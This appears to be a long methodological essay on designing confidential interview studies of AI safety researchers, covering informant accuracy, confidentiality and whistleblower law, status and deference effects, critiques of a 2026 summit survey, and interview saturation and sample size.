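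Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, attributed many errors in informants' reports to how memory works. They asked people who had attended one meeting of a university colloquium who else had been there. The attendees tended to list absent regulars and forget occasional visitors who had come. The researchers concluded that the "best" informants are good for stable, long-run patterns, while the "worst" can be better for the details of one unusual event. For an AI safety study, this suggests asking a veteran what a laboratory normally works on, but also asking a newcomer or visitor about the meeting at which it dropped a project.

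Questions can also create false memories. In another experiment that Bernard and colleagues describe, researchers asked people leaving restaurants what the waiters had been wearing. None of the restaurants had any waiters, yet people's answers agreed better about the waiters than about the waitresses. The customers seem to have accepted the question's premise and described what waiters usually wear. Similarly, "Why has the field neglected this topic?" assumes that the field has neglected it. An informant can fluently explain neglect that doesn't exist, so "Who works on this?" is a safer question.

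Even that question will produce an incomplete list, because people asked to name their contacts forget some of them (Brewer, 2000). A prompt helps a little. In one set of health surveys, patients failed to report 84% of clinic visits for chronic conditions once four months had passed, compared with 66% when they had a checklist of conditions. An interviewer could first ask for names unprompted, then show a list of known teams and ask who is missing.

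Gently challenging an informant may also reveal whether they are remembering or guessing. David Kronenfeld, who co-wrote the review, tried this in an unpublished experiment with people who had just attended a talk in a room with a blue chalkboard. Every other chalkboard on campus was green. People who said this one was green mostly backed down when he challenged them, while those who said blue held firm. This probably works less well on a claim that the informant has defended in public for years. For those claims, it is better to ask "How do you know?", because "I was on the team" and "everyone says so" deserve different weight.

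### One person speaking for an organisation

An interviewer who asks one employee what a company is working on relies on that person to speak for hundreds of colleagues. Management researchers often do this, and Phillips (1981), in *Assessing Measurement Error in Key Informant Reports*, tested the practice in 506 wholesale-distribution companies. Phillips compared several informants' accounts of each company's products and its power over suppliers and customers. These accounts often failed tests of validity. Random error and the informant's position in the company accounted for much of the variation, and Phillips suspected that questions about power required more complex social judgements than informants could reliably make.

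One remedy is to interview at least two people from each organisation. Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting Interorganizational Research Using Key Informants*, noted that there may not be a second person who knows enough, and that the two may disagree. They had informants who disagreed discuss the question until they settled on an answer. This could work for a question such as team size, but it would be a bad idea for a confidential study because it reveals each informant to the other. A junior employee may also simply defer to a senior colleague.

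If nobody can check the answers, agreement between informants still says something about who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) turned this idea into a model. Suppose that each question has L possible answers, and that informant i knows the right one with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. Two informants will match whenever both know the answer, and one time in L otherwise, so their rate of agreement is:

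m = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) ÷ L

For yes-or-no questions, L is 2 and the formula simplifies to DᵢDⱼ = 2m − 1. Suppose informants A and B agree on 86% of such questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.81, the square of the share of answers A knows. The researcher can therefore calculate, without looking up any answers, that A knows 90% of them, B 80% and C 60%.

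The model assumes that each question has one right answer and that people make their mistakes independently. The second assumption is doubtful in a field where people share offices and exchange rumours. If B and C have picked up the same false rumours and now agree on 85% of questions instead of 74%, the same calculation puts B's knowledge at 97% and C's at 72%, and lowers A's to 75% because A hasn't heard the rumours. Because of the first assumption, the model can't be used for judgements about how much work there should be.

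### What alignment researchers believed about one another

In early 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking for their own views and their guesses about what the alignment community as a whole believed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported how well the guesses matched the researchers' actual views. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is about as capable as people in all areas.

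| Topic | Respondents' own view | Their guess about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most promising directions | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same |
| AGI within five years | Most didn't expect it | Most expect it |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Fairly hopeful | Not very hopeful |
| Whether work on AI capabilities and alignment conflict | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
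| Making alignment research more multidisciplinary | Over 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

They also overestimated by about two and a half times how much the community values high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic or collaboration skills.

This fits the Mexican findings fairly well. Researchers can see which directions are popular from papers, job adverts and grants, but they have to infer what colleagues privately expect. AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement suggests how such inferences go wrong. Respondents expected other members to rate AI risk and other existential risks as more promising causes than they actually did (4.43 against 3.84 on a five-point scale). Their guesses were closer to where the movement's money went than to what its members thought. Someone who tells an interviewer that "the field doesn't care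 about X" may likewise know only that nobody has funded it.

AE Studio recruited almost everyone who took its survey by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter, who had started the survey and given up, suspected that respondents were more junior and less involved than readers would assume from the words "alignment researcher" or "organisation leader". The commenter also suspected that senior people wouldn't spend time on a survey from a little-known company. AE Studio replied that the respondents came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. About 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The survey took about 15 minutes, and each eligible response earned a $40 donation to charity.

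The reply shows that most respondents were alignment researchers, but not that they resembled the senior people a funder would interview. An organisation needed only one respondent to appear on the list, and only about 40% of the sample had been in the field for two years or more. Respondents chose which organisation received their donation, and 63 of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp and MATS, two programmes that train newcomers. This fits the commenter's suspicion, but doesn't prove that these respondents were recent trainees.

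The objection also affects the comparison, because Berg and colleagues compared guesses about the community with the views of only the people who answered. If staff at the leading companies expected AGI sooner than forum readers did and mostly ignored the survey, respondents who guessed that their colleagues expected it within five years could have been right. The safest approach is to ask informants for their own beliefs and combine the answers, instead of asking them what the field believes.

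Respondents generally agreed that existing research didn't cover the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio, which favours neglected approaches, saw this as support for pursuing more of them. However, this agreement didn't show which approaches were missing. The survey took its list of research directions from the Shallow Review, so respondents could rate only those directions, and they were most enthusiastic about two that were already popular. An interviewer who asks only which research is promising may hear about the crowded areas even from people who think the field is too narrow.

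### Developers who felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, found that people can misjudge even the effect of a tool they have just used. In a randomised trial published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

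In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up. Tasks took about 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and about 4% less for new recruits, though both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real speed-up was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed tasks on which AI may have helped most. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and neither trial shows how much they help now, but the first is still a good test of how well developers judge AI's effect on their own speed.

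The developers knew what they had done, but they couldn't observe how long the same task would have taken otherwise. Much of what informants say about gaps is also about what would have happened under different conditions, such as "one more team would have solved this by now" or "we only failed because we ran out of computing power". An interviewer should treat these claims as guesses and ask what the team tried, for how long and with how many people. Those are facts that a colleague might be able to confirm.

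### What a promise of confidentiality does

Confidentiality means the researcher knows who gave an answer and promises not to reveal it. Anonymity means nobody knows who gave it, which is impossible in an interview but easy in an online form.

In *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (1995), Singer, Von Thurn and Miller reviewed experiments in which some participants got stronger assurances of confidentiality than others. The assurances slightly improved responses to sensitive questions and made no real difference to other questions. In 1992, Singer and other colleagues also found that elaborate assurances can make people less willing to take part, apparently because they conclude that the questions must be worrying. For an interviewer, a plain sentence about who will see the notes is probably better than a page of legal language.

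Anonymity may have a larger effect than confidentiality. When Anthony Ong and David Weiss (2000) asked students who had cheated on a task whether they had cheated, 74% of those promised anonymity admitted it, compared with 25% of those promised only confidentiality. In their review *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan (2007) concluded that people admit more on a form or a computer than to an interviewer.

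In three studies of college students, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity sometimes increased reports of embarrassing things but consistently made answers less accurate, apparently because students took less care when nobody could hold them accountable for their answers. The title, *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, is a little stronger than three student samples can support. A sensible compromise is a confidential interview followed by an anonymous form with one or two questions that people might dodge in person, such as whether their team's main project is working.

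None of these experiments involved senior people talking about their own field, and such people have different worries. A researcher who depends on grants may fear the funder more than the public. If the interviewer works for that funder, a promise not to publish names doesn't address that fear. An outside interviewer who passes on only combined results can offer more protection, provided the funder agrees in advance not to ask who said what.

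Some interviewers also leave the recorder off to put people at ease, as RAND and Irregular did, but they then have to rely on memory or notes. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018) report that people may recall fewer than 20% of the specific ideas in a conversation after a short delay, and that they remember their own words better than the other person's. What they do recall without prompting is reasonably likely to be accurate. An interviewer working from memory would therefore forget more of what the informant said than of what they said themselves, and could overestimate how much the informant agreed with them. Having a second person take notes solves much of this problem. USAID, the American aid agency, advised interviewers to write up their notes in detail immediately after each interview.

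### What confidential interviews gain and lose

Insiders already say a good deal in public, so a confidential interview should focus on what they haven't said there. In January 2025, members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team published a list of research they would like to see. They said that research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer was important but underexplored. They also suggested automatically detecting inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one doesn't, a problem that, as far as they knew, no one had explored. The team wanted progress on many of these directions but lacked the capacity to pursue them itself.

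An Anthropic researcher asked in confidence for a list of open problems would mostly repeat what is in this document. An interviewer would learn more by asking which of these problems the team had already tried, what happened, and which ones it would drop its current work for. Staff have good reasons not to answer these questions on the record. Unpublished results may belong to the employer, discussing a failed project may embarrass a colleague, and a company's real priorities may differ from those on its website.

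Readers can't check what an unnamed person says or know what that person stands to gain. Someone who works on interpretability and calls it neglected may be right, but they are also making a case for funding their own field. Someone who calls a rival's approach a dead end may be passing on valuable inside knowledge or acting on a grudge, and the rival can't answer a criticism they don't know about. The interviewer can reduce these problems by asking all informants about their stakes and reporting those stakes without names, for example "Seven people called this topic neglected, and five of them work on it." The interviewer should also put serious criticisms to someone on the other side, without revealing who made them. USAID advises recording each informant's position and the reason for including them, which lets the researcher check later who had an interest in what.

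In a small field, leaving out names may not be enough to protect informants. Suppose 60 of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers study interpretability, a third of those live in London, and a fifth of the Londoners are senior. The phrase "a senior interpretability researcher in London" then describes four people. Each added detail helps readers judge the claim but also makes it easier to work out who made it. The informant should decide how much detail to include, ideally after seeing the exact words the interviewer plans to publish.

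Interviewers also shouldn't promise more than the law allows. Boston College promised former Northern Irish paramilitaries that it would keep their recorded interviews sealed until they died. From 2011, US authorities subpoenaed the recordings on behalf of British police, and the courts made the college hand some of them over. A researcher who won't need to know who said what after the analysis can then destroy the key linking names to notes.

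### What staff may legally say

Most AI company employees sign confidentiality agreements, which usually cover unpublished research. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had gone further, pressing departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it, but not from their duty to protect trade secrets. An interviewer should ask former staff whether any agreement limits what they can say, because otherwise it is easy to assume that those who say nothing about a company have nothing to report.

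Whistleblower laws override confidentiality agreements only for certain people, subjects and recipients. A long-standing federal rule bars American companies from using them to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI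 Act since August 2026, mainly for reports made within the organisation or to authorities. It covers public disclosures only under narrow conditions.

An interviewer studying research gaps is not one of these recipients, and a remark like "we stopped working on this and I think that was a mistake" is rarely a report of danger or lawbreaking. An employee who shares confidential results in such an interview could therefore lose their job or be sued, with little protection from these laws. The interviewer should tell informants at the start not to share anything they are bound to keep secret. Some useful questions can be answered without confidential information, such as "Would you advise a funder to pay for this?" An informant may be able to answer no without explaining why, but then the interviewer can't tell whether the reason is a failed experiment or a dislike of the topic. If an informant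 describes a real danger, the interviewer should refer them to a lawyer or an official reporting channel and not use the account as interview material.

### Asking people and reading records

Access to a company's records can settle questions that interviews leave open. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. If a researcher says that a team tried an idea for two months and failed, an outside interviewer has only the researcher's word and whatever a second informant can add. An evaluator with access like METR's might be able to read the experiment's results, check how much computing power it used and talk to the people who ran it.

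Access like this still covers only one company, and records mostly show what people did and wrote down. They may not include a manager's reasons for thinking a project wasn't worth starting, and they can't show whether the manager was right. The six METR staff are also there to assess Anthropic's risks, so a funder can't send them to look for neglected research.

Most interviewers will never get such access, but they can often ask an informant to check a simple record instead of relying on memory. An informant who isn't free to share a document may still be able to check a calendar for when a project ended, or count the people on a team's public page during the call.

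## How seniority and status shape the answers

Funders usually want to hear from senior researchers, and referral chains lead to prominent people even when nobody plans it. The head of an interpretability team may tell an interviewer that the field needs more interpretability research partly because they have spent ten years on it. Two former students may say the same thing because they trust their old supervisor's judgement. The funder may then take the claim more seriously than if a doctoral student had made it.

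The team head's attachment, the students' deference and the funder's extra respect are separate problems. Interviewing more people reduces the influence of one person's attachment, but it doesn't help against deference if the extra people repeat the same opinion. Removing names from the transcripts makes a reader less likely to be swayed by a famous one, but it doesn't change the answers. Deference and extra respect are both status effects, in which someone's standing, rather than the evidence, changes what people say or how others judge it.

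### Attachment to established work

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. But according to *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), researchers who tested whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas found little evidence of this. They suspected that it is easier to resist new ideas in everyday research, because few of its results are strong enough to force agreement.

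People who say what research is missing are judging work that has no results yet. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested how experts judge ideas at that stage. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 evaluators was randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

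Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose expertise was most distant. Evaluators also marked down the most novel fifth of proposals, though a little novelty raised the score. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

Senior evaluators in the study by Boudreau and colleagues didn't seem to be protecting their own areas from competition. They treated proposals close to their own work much as junior evaluators did. Evaluators also weren't especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, which would have been the most threatening competition. Boudreau and colleagues thought that experts see more of the flaws in familiar work, and misjudge very unfamiliar work because they interpret it with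 knowledge that doesn't fit. They couldn't rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse.

Reviewers may not penalise novelty in every setting. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a later analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and what reviewers recommended, and physics reviewers somewhat favoured novel papers. But journal reviewers can see what an unusual idea led to, unlike an informant judging a possible research gap, so the grant experiment is probably the closer comparison.

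When an informant dismisses an unfamiliar idea, the interviewer should ask for specific objections. A funder can check a claim like "it would need access to model weights that no university has", while "it isn't promising" may only mean that the idea is strange. An informant's long list of problems with their own area also doesn't show that the area is in worse shape than those they know less well.

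### What senior people know

The medical school experiment hid applicants' names, but an interviewee usually knows exactly which teams would benefit from a recommendation. A closer comparison is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists decide which grant applications to support. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area.

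Li counted a committee member as a close expert if they had cited the applicant's earlier work, and measured a project's quality by its later citations. A reviewer who merely favours their own area would improve the chances of weak and strong applications alike, while one who knows the area well would mainly help the strong ones. Committees with a close expert were better at distinguishing applications that went on to earn many citations from those that didn't.

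Close experts' knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding these experts would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. This is a small loss, and citations are a poor measure of quality for a study of research gaps, because when few people work on a topic, few can cite a paper on it.

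Still, these results suggest putting different questions to different people. A senior interpretability researcher is well placed to judge which of five interpretability projects is most likely to work. Whether interpretability deserves more money than another area is a question for several people, most of whom don't work on interpretability. Senior people may also be the only ones who remember a project that a team dropped years ago.

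### Deference and the work nobody starts

Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to small subfields of the life sciences when a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and 3,076 subfields in which those scientists had recently published. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. An algorithm defined each subfield by the words and keywords in its papers, so the boundaries didn't depend on who worked with or cited whom.

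After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Most of this growth came from scientists new or nearly new to the subfield, not from the star's established competitors. These newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on ideas from outside it. Their papers were also unusually influential, and the number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

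The stars had apparently not been blocking outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and three edited journals. The more eminent the star, the more outsiders published after the star's death. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% when the star had received more NIH funding than the median, compared with about 1% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging such an eminent scientist had been enough to keep outsiders away. They also found tentative signs that surviving collaborators with influence over funding or publication could keep outsiders away even after the star's death.

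Interviews in one of these subfields before the star's death would probably not have revealed this gap. The star had no reason to notice who wasn't applying, and the people who later did the work were outside the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their findings to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, and AI safety is much younger and smaller. But the study shows that a field can lack valuable work even when nobody in it decided against that work.

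Deference also distorts the answers interviewers do get. Suppose that 30% of researchers would call a topic neglected if they thought for themselves, but 40% adopt the opinion of one prominent person. If that person thinks the topic is neglected, apparent support is 40% + (60% × 30%) = 58%. If the person disagrees, it is 18%. In 20 interviews, that person's opinion would change the expected number of researchers calling the topic neglected from about four to about 12, and interviewers could not tell why from the count alone.

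Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers, Transformer reported. Hendrycks is also a prominent figure with research priorities of his own. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a more mundane mechanism, in which students need advisers and funders need people to fund. A student can choose a topic because it is funded without believing that the funder is right. To separate belief from the influence of funding, an interviewer could ask what the informant would work on if any topic they chose would be funded.

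### The weight readers give a name

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much an author's name changes how experts judge the same text. The text was a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Both also co-authored the experiment. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 submitted reports.

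In the cleanest comparison, 313 reviewers agreed to review the paper before seeing any author's name. Each then received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua, or no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised reviewers' ratings of specific features, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person carries over to everything they produce. Reviewers were probably not trying to win favour, since neither author would learn who had reviewed the paper. The experiment used one paper and one extremely famous author, so the effect of a well-known AI safety researcher's name could be much smaller.

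Some evidence points to a similar effect in computer science. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading conferences, with 21,535 articles in total. Newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

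It can be reasonable to trust a person with a good record when there is nothing else to go on, but the author's name influenced the reviewers even though they had the whole paper. Someone reading an interview study often has only a sentence or two, so a description such as "a founder of a leading safety organisation" could easily count for more than the argument.

As a precaution, a second person can remove names, employers and job titles from the transcripts before anyone rates the arguments. The researcher can restore these details when assessing factual claims, because it matters whether the informant was on the team they are describing. In a field this small, the rater may still recognise some speakers.

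### What the February 2026 survey found

Attachment, deference and respect for well-known names came up in a dispute over a survey that attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security filled out in February. The summit is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who work on existential risk. The published results covered the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, and described attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the field.

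The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents gave the highest average rating, +0.78, to AI-enabled human takeover, such as a group of people using AI to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover, in which the AI system seizes control, averaged −0.14.

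If the answers had a standard deviation of about 1, which is plausible on a five-point scale, the standard error of each average would be about 0.13. The +0.78 would then be far too large to be due to chance, while the −0.14 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The −0.14 also combines two groups with opposing views. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

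The organisers also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. Respondents could choose up to three of 14, and the most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%.

Technical research's rank of tenth out of 14 makes its result look worse than it was. It got about nine votes, and the average option would have received 12 if all 58 people who answered had used their three choices. The question was also about additional resources, so someone who considers technical research the most important work could leave it out because it already has more money than the other options.

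One critic suspected that respondents had also understood "on the current margin" differently. Some may have wanted more for every risk, while others may have assumed a fixed budget. One respondent's comment backs up this suspicion. They thought all the issues deserved much more support and so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. A slightly negative average for misaligned AI could mean that respondents thought it had too much money, or only that other risks had too little.

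### Did the invitations and memos produce the agreement?

The same critic's main objection was that the event had created an echo chamber. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain set of ideas. Widely read memos by high-status people, some of them on the organisers' reading list, then argued for prioritising AI-enabled human takeover more. When the organisers polled these attendees and published the result as the opinion of leaders in AI safety, they were mostly amplifying existing voices. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

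The organiser who replied accepted part of this. Some talks and some of the most popular memos had stressed the risk, and some people had answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Attendees heavily upvoted memos about the risks from AI systems that do what their users want, while some of the highlighted memos did less well. The organiser also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data.

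Attendees may have upvoted those memos because they already agreed with them, because the memos persuaded them, or because they respected the writers. The timing of the answers would be more informative than the votes. If the memos persuaded people, those who answered after reading them should have given human takeover higher scores than those who answered before. If early and late answers were alike, the memos probably had little effect, though the invitations could still have produced the agreement. The organisers could test this if they recorded when each person answered and when each memo went up. Even then, people who answer early may differ in other ways from those who answer late.

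The organiser's reply is weaker on the invitations. The organiser said it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people with a particular outlook. Another commenter pointed out that several other groups also care about existential risk, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the commenter's five groups were decently represented.

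This commenter was more concerned about the word "leaders". Each group has only a few people whose ideas shape what the others think, so a gathering as large as the Summit inevitably averages their answers with those of much less influential people. The commenter suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the biggest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling result.

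The critics' suggestions lead to different samples. A funder who wants to know what the most influential thinkers believe should interview perhaps a dozen of them by name, including those who disagree most, while one interested in the whole field needs a broad sample and shouldn't call its members leaders. The Summit survey is useful for learning what attendees of one influential event wanted, and people who cite it should describe it that way.

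### How a later post used the result

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from mid-2026, argues that extra effort in AI safety does more good through advocacy than through research. It argues that companies and governments already know of many useful safety measures but aren't applying them, because few policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Near the top, it cites the February survey as finding that advocacy, policy and governance were the top priorities of AI safety leaders.

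That is an accurate report of the ranking, but the survey gives the argument only limited support. It shows that attendees wanted more resources for advocacy, but not that they thought research was no longer a bottleneck. A vote for "policy and governance" could even have been a vote for policy research. According to the published summary of the event, the memos broadly agreed on a different constraint, a shortage of talent. The post's short citation also omits that the result came from 58 people choosing up to three options each, and that critics had disputed how representative they were.

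The post has better evidence than the survey. It reports that AI governance in the US has roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Anyone can check these counts, and they don't depend on who attended the Summit. They show that there is little advocacy, but not that adding more would achieve more than adding research. The author discloses running a think tank that does advocacy and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The author also says that research is still the right response to open questions and that the post does not argue for stopping it.

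The post claims that the field gives more status to research than to advocacy. If so, the respondents who chose advocacy were going against that incentive, which makes their answers somewhat more credible. But this depends on what the most respected people at the Summit thought, since advocacy could have been popular there even if it was unfashionable in the wider field.

### Getting answers that depend less on status

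The organisers could have avoided much of the argument over memos by closing the survey before anyone saw the agenda or reading list. In an interview study, the researcher can send each person two or three questions in advance and ask for written answers before describing what anyone else has said. Delphi panels keep answers anonymous between rounds for a similar reason. If a workshop follows, repeating the questions afterwards would show how much people changed their answers, and whether they moved closer to the view of the most senior person in the room.

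The researcher should also interview junior people, separately from their managers. Junior people often know which experiments a team is actually running, and can say whether they have avoided a topic because of what someone senior thinks of it. They may defer more than senior people do and usually know less about what earlier teams tried, so the researcher still needs to interview both groups. If eight of ten senior informants call a topic neglected and only two of ten junior ones do, the researcher should report both figures and find out why they differ.

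Outsiders are harder to choose because the group includes almost everyone. The findings of Azoulay and colleagues suggest looking for people who could do the work but haven't entered the field, such as a computer security researcher who considered applying for a safety grant and decided against it. Asking them what put them off may reveal a barrier that people inside the field have never faced.

Interviewers should ask what the informant has observed before asking what they think. Someone who has just said a topic is badly neglected may feel some pressure to give a low number when asked how many people work on it. The interviewer should therefore ask for the number first, then ask whether the field needs more work on the topic.

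After an informant gives an opinion, the interviewer can ask when they formed it and whose argument persuaded them. People won't always remember, and some won't want to admit they are following someone else. But if seven of the twelve people who call a topic neglected mention the same memo, the researcher should report this and assess the memo's argument directly.

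## How many interviews are enough, and what counts of mentions show

Adding junior people and outsiders makes an interview study longer, and the researcher usually has to set a budget before the first interview. Most researchers justify their number of interviews by saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up nothing new. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 as part of a method for building theories from interviews and observations.

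The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* are about average for software engineering, a neighbouring field. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (*How Many Interviews Are Enough in a Software Engineering Study?*, 2026) found a mean of 17.35 interviewees, with a range from one to 100, in 427 papers from 2016 to 2025. They read 14 of the papers closely for the reasons behind the number of interviewees, which were often implicit.

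### Where the rule of twelve comes from

Many researchers plan for about 12 interviews because of *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006). The study used interviews with 30 sex workers in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria about how women discuss sex and how accurately they report it to researchers. Analysts labelled each idea in the transcripts with a code and counted the new codes after every six interviews. These are the results for Ghana:

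| Interviews | New codes | Share of all 109 codes found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 80 | 73% |
| 7–12 | 20 | 92% |
| 13–18 | 5 | 96% |
| 19–24 | 2 | 98% |
| 25–30 | 2 | 100% |

The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five codes, one of which was new in substance. Common ideas came up especially early, with 34 of the 36 most frequent codes across both countries appearing in the first six interviews.

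Guest, Bunce and Johnson interviewed women who had a lot in common, and asked them all the same questions in the same order. They warned that 12 interviews would probably be too few for a mixed group or a vague subject. A study of what AI safety research is missing has both problems, since it might include an interpretability researcher, a lawyer and a grantmaker, and its subject is the whole field. For comparing groups, Guest, Bunce and Johnson suggested interviewing 12 people from each, so comparing company researchers, academics, policy staff and funders would take 48 interviews.

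Later studies mostly agree with the figure of 12, under similar conditions. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed 16 tests that used real interviews. Excluding a few outliers, the tests reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. Most of the tests concerned health and sampled similar people, such as patients with the same disease. In one study of HIV care, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but it took 16 to 24 to understand what people meant by them. Researchers studying gaps need that understanding too, because funders can do little with the name of a neglected topic unless they know why people think it matters.

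### Why saturation can be misleading

All these percentages are calculated from the codes a study eventually found, not from everything interviewees could have said. A study that stops early therefore looks more complete than it is. As an extreme example, *Knowledge-Based Support for Adhesive Selection* (2023) reported saturation after four interviews. The running total of codes was 15, then 23, 25 and 26, and the study counted the last interview as saturation because it added only one code, an increase of less than 5%.

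New codes keep appearing even in larger studies. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined five studies of patients or doctors, with 30 to 70 interviews each. Researchers had found 90% of the codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new code appeared in the final interview or close to it. About half of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point came up in only one interview. These are minor details in many studies, but in a study of research gaps, one could be the only report of a project that a team tried and dropped.

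The choice of stopping rule also matters. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes dividing the number of new codes in each later run of interviews by the number of codes in the first batch. A common threshold for stopping is 5%. Applied to the Ghanaian interviews in batches of six, the rule gives 25% for interviews 7–12 (20 ÷ 80), 6% for 13–18 and 2.5% for 19–24. The data behind the rule of 12 would therefore meet the 5% threshold only after 24 interviews.

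Another rule is to analyse ten interviews, then stop once three more in a row add nothing new. Three such interviews are only weak evidence that further ones would add nothing. Even if each further interview had a 63% chance of producing something new, three in a row would produce nothing new 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Saturation can also come from shallow questioning. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, scary things or what mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where one more person is expected to add less than one new item. They estimated that the median topic needed 75 people to reach saturation, but only 16 when they kept just the first three answers from each person. An interviewer who moves on after three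 answers will therefore usually reach saturation sooner but learn less.

Hennink and Kaiser left this study out of their comparison because lists differ from free-flowing conversation. But "What is the field neglecting?" is close to a request for a list, so the larger figure is a useful warning.

### The chance of hearing a view at least once

A researcher can estimate what a study is likely to miss without relying on saturation. Suppose that a share p of the field would raise a certain view if interviewed. One randomly chosen person fails to raise it with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen people all fail to raise it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of hearing the view at least once is therefore:

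1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

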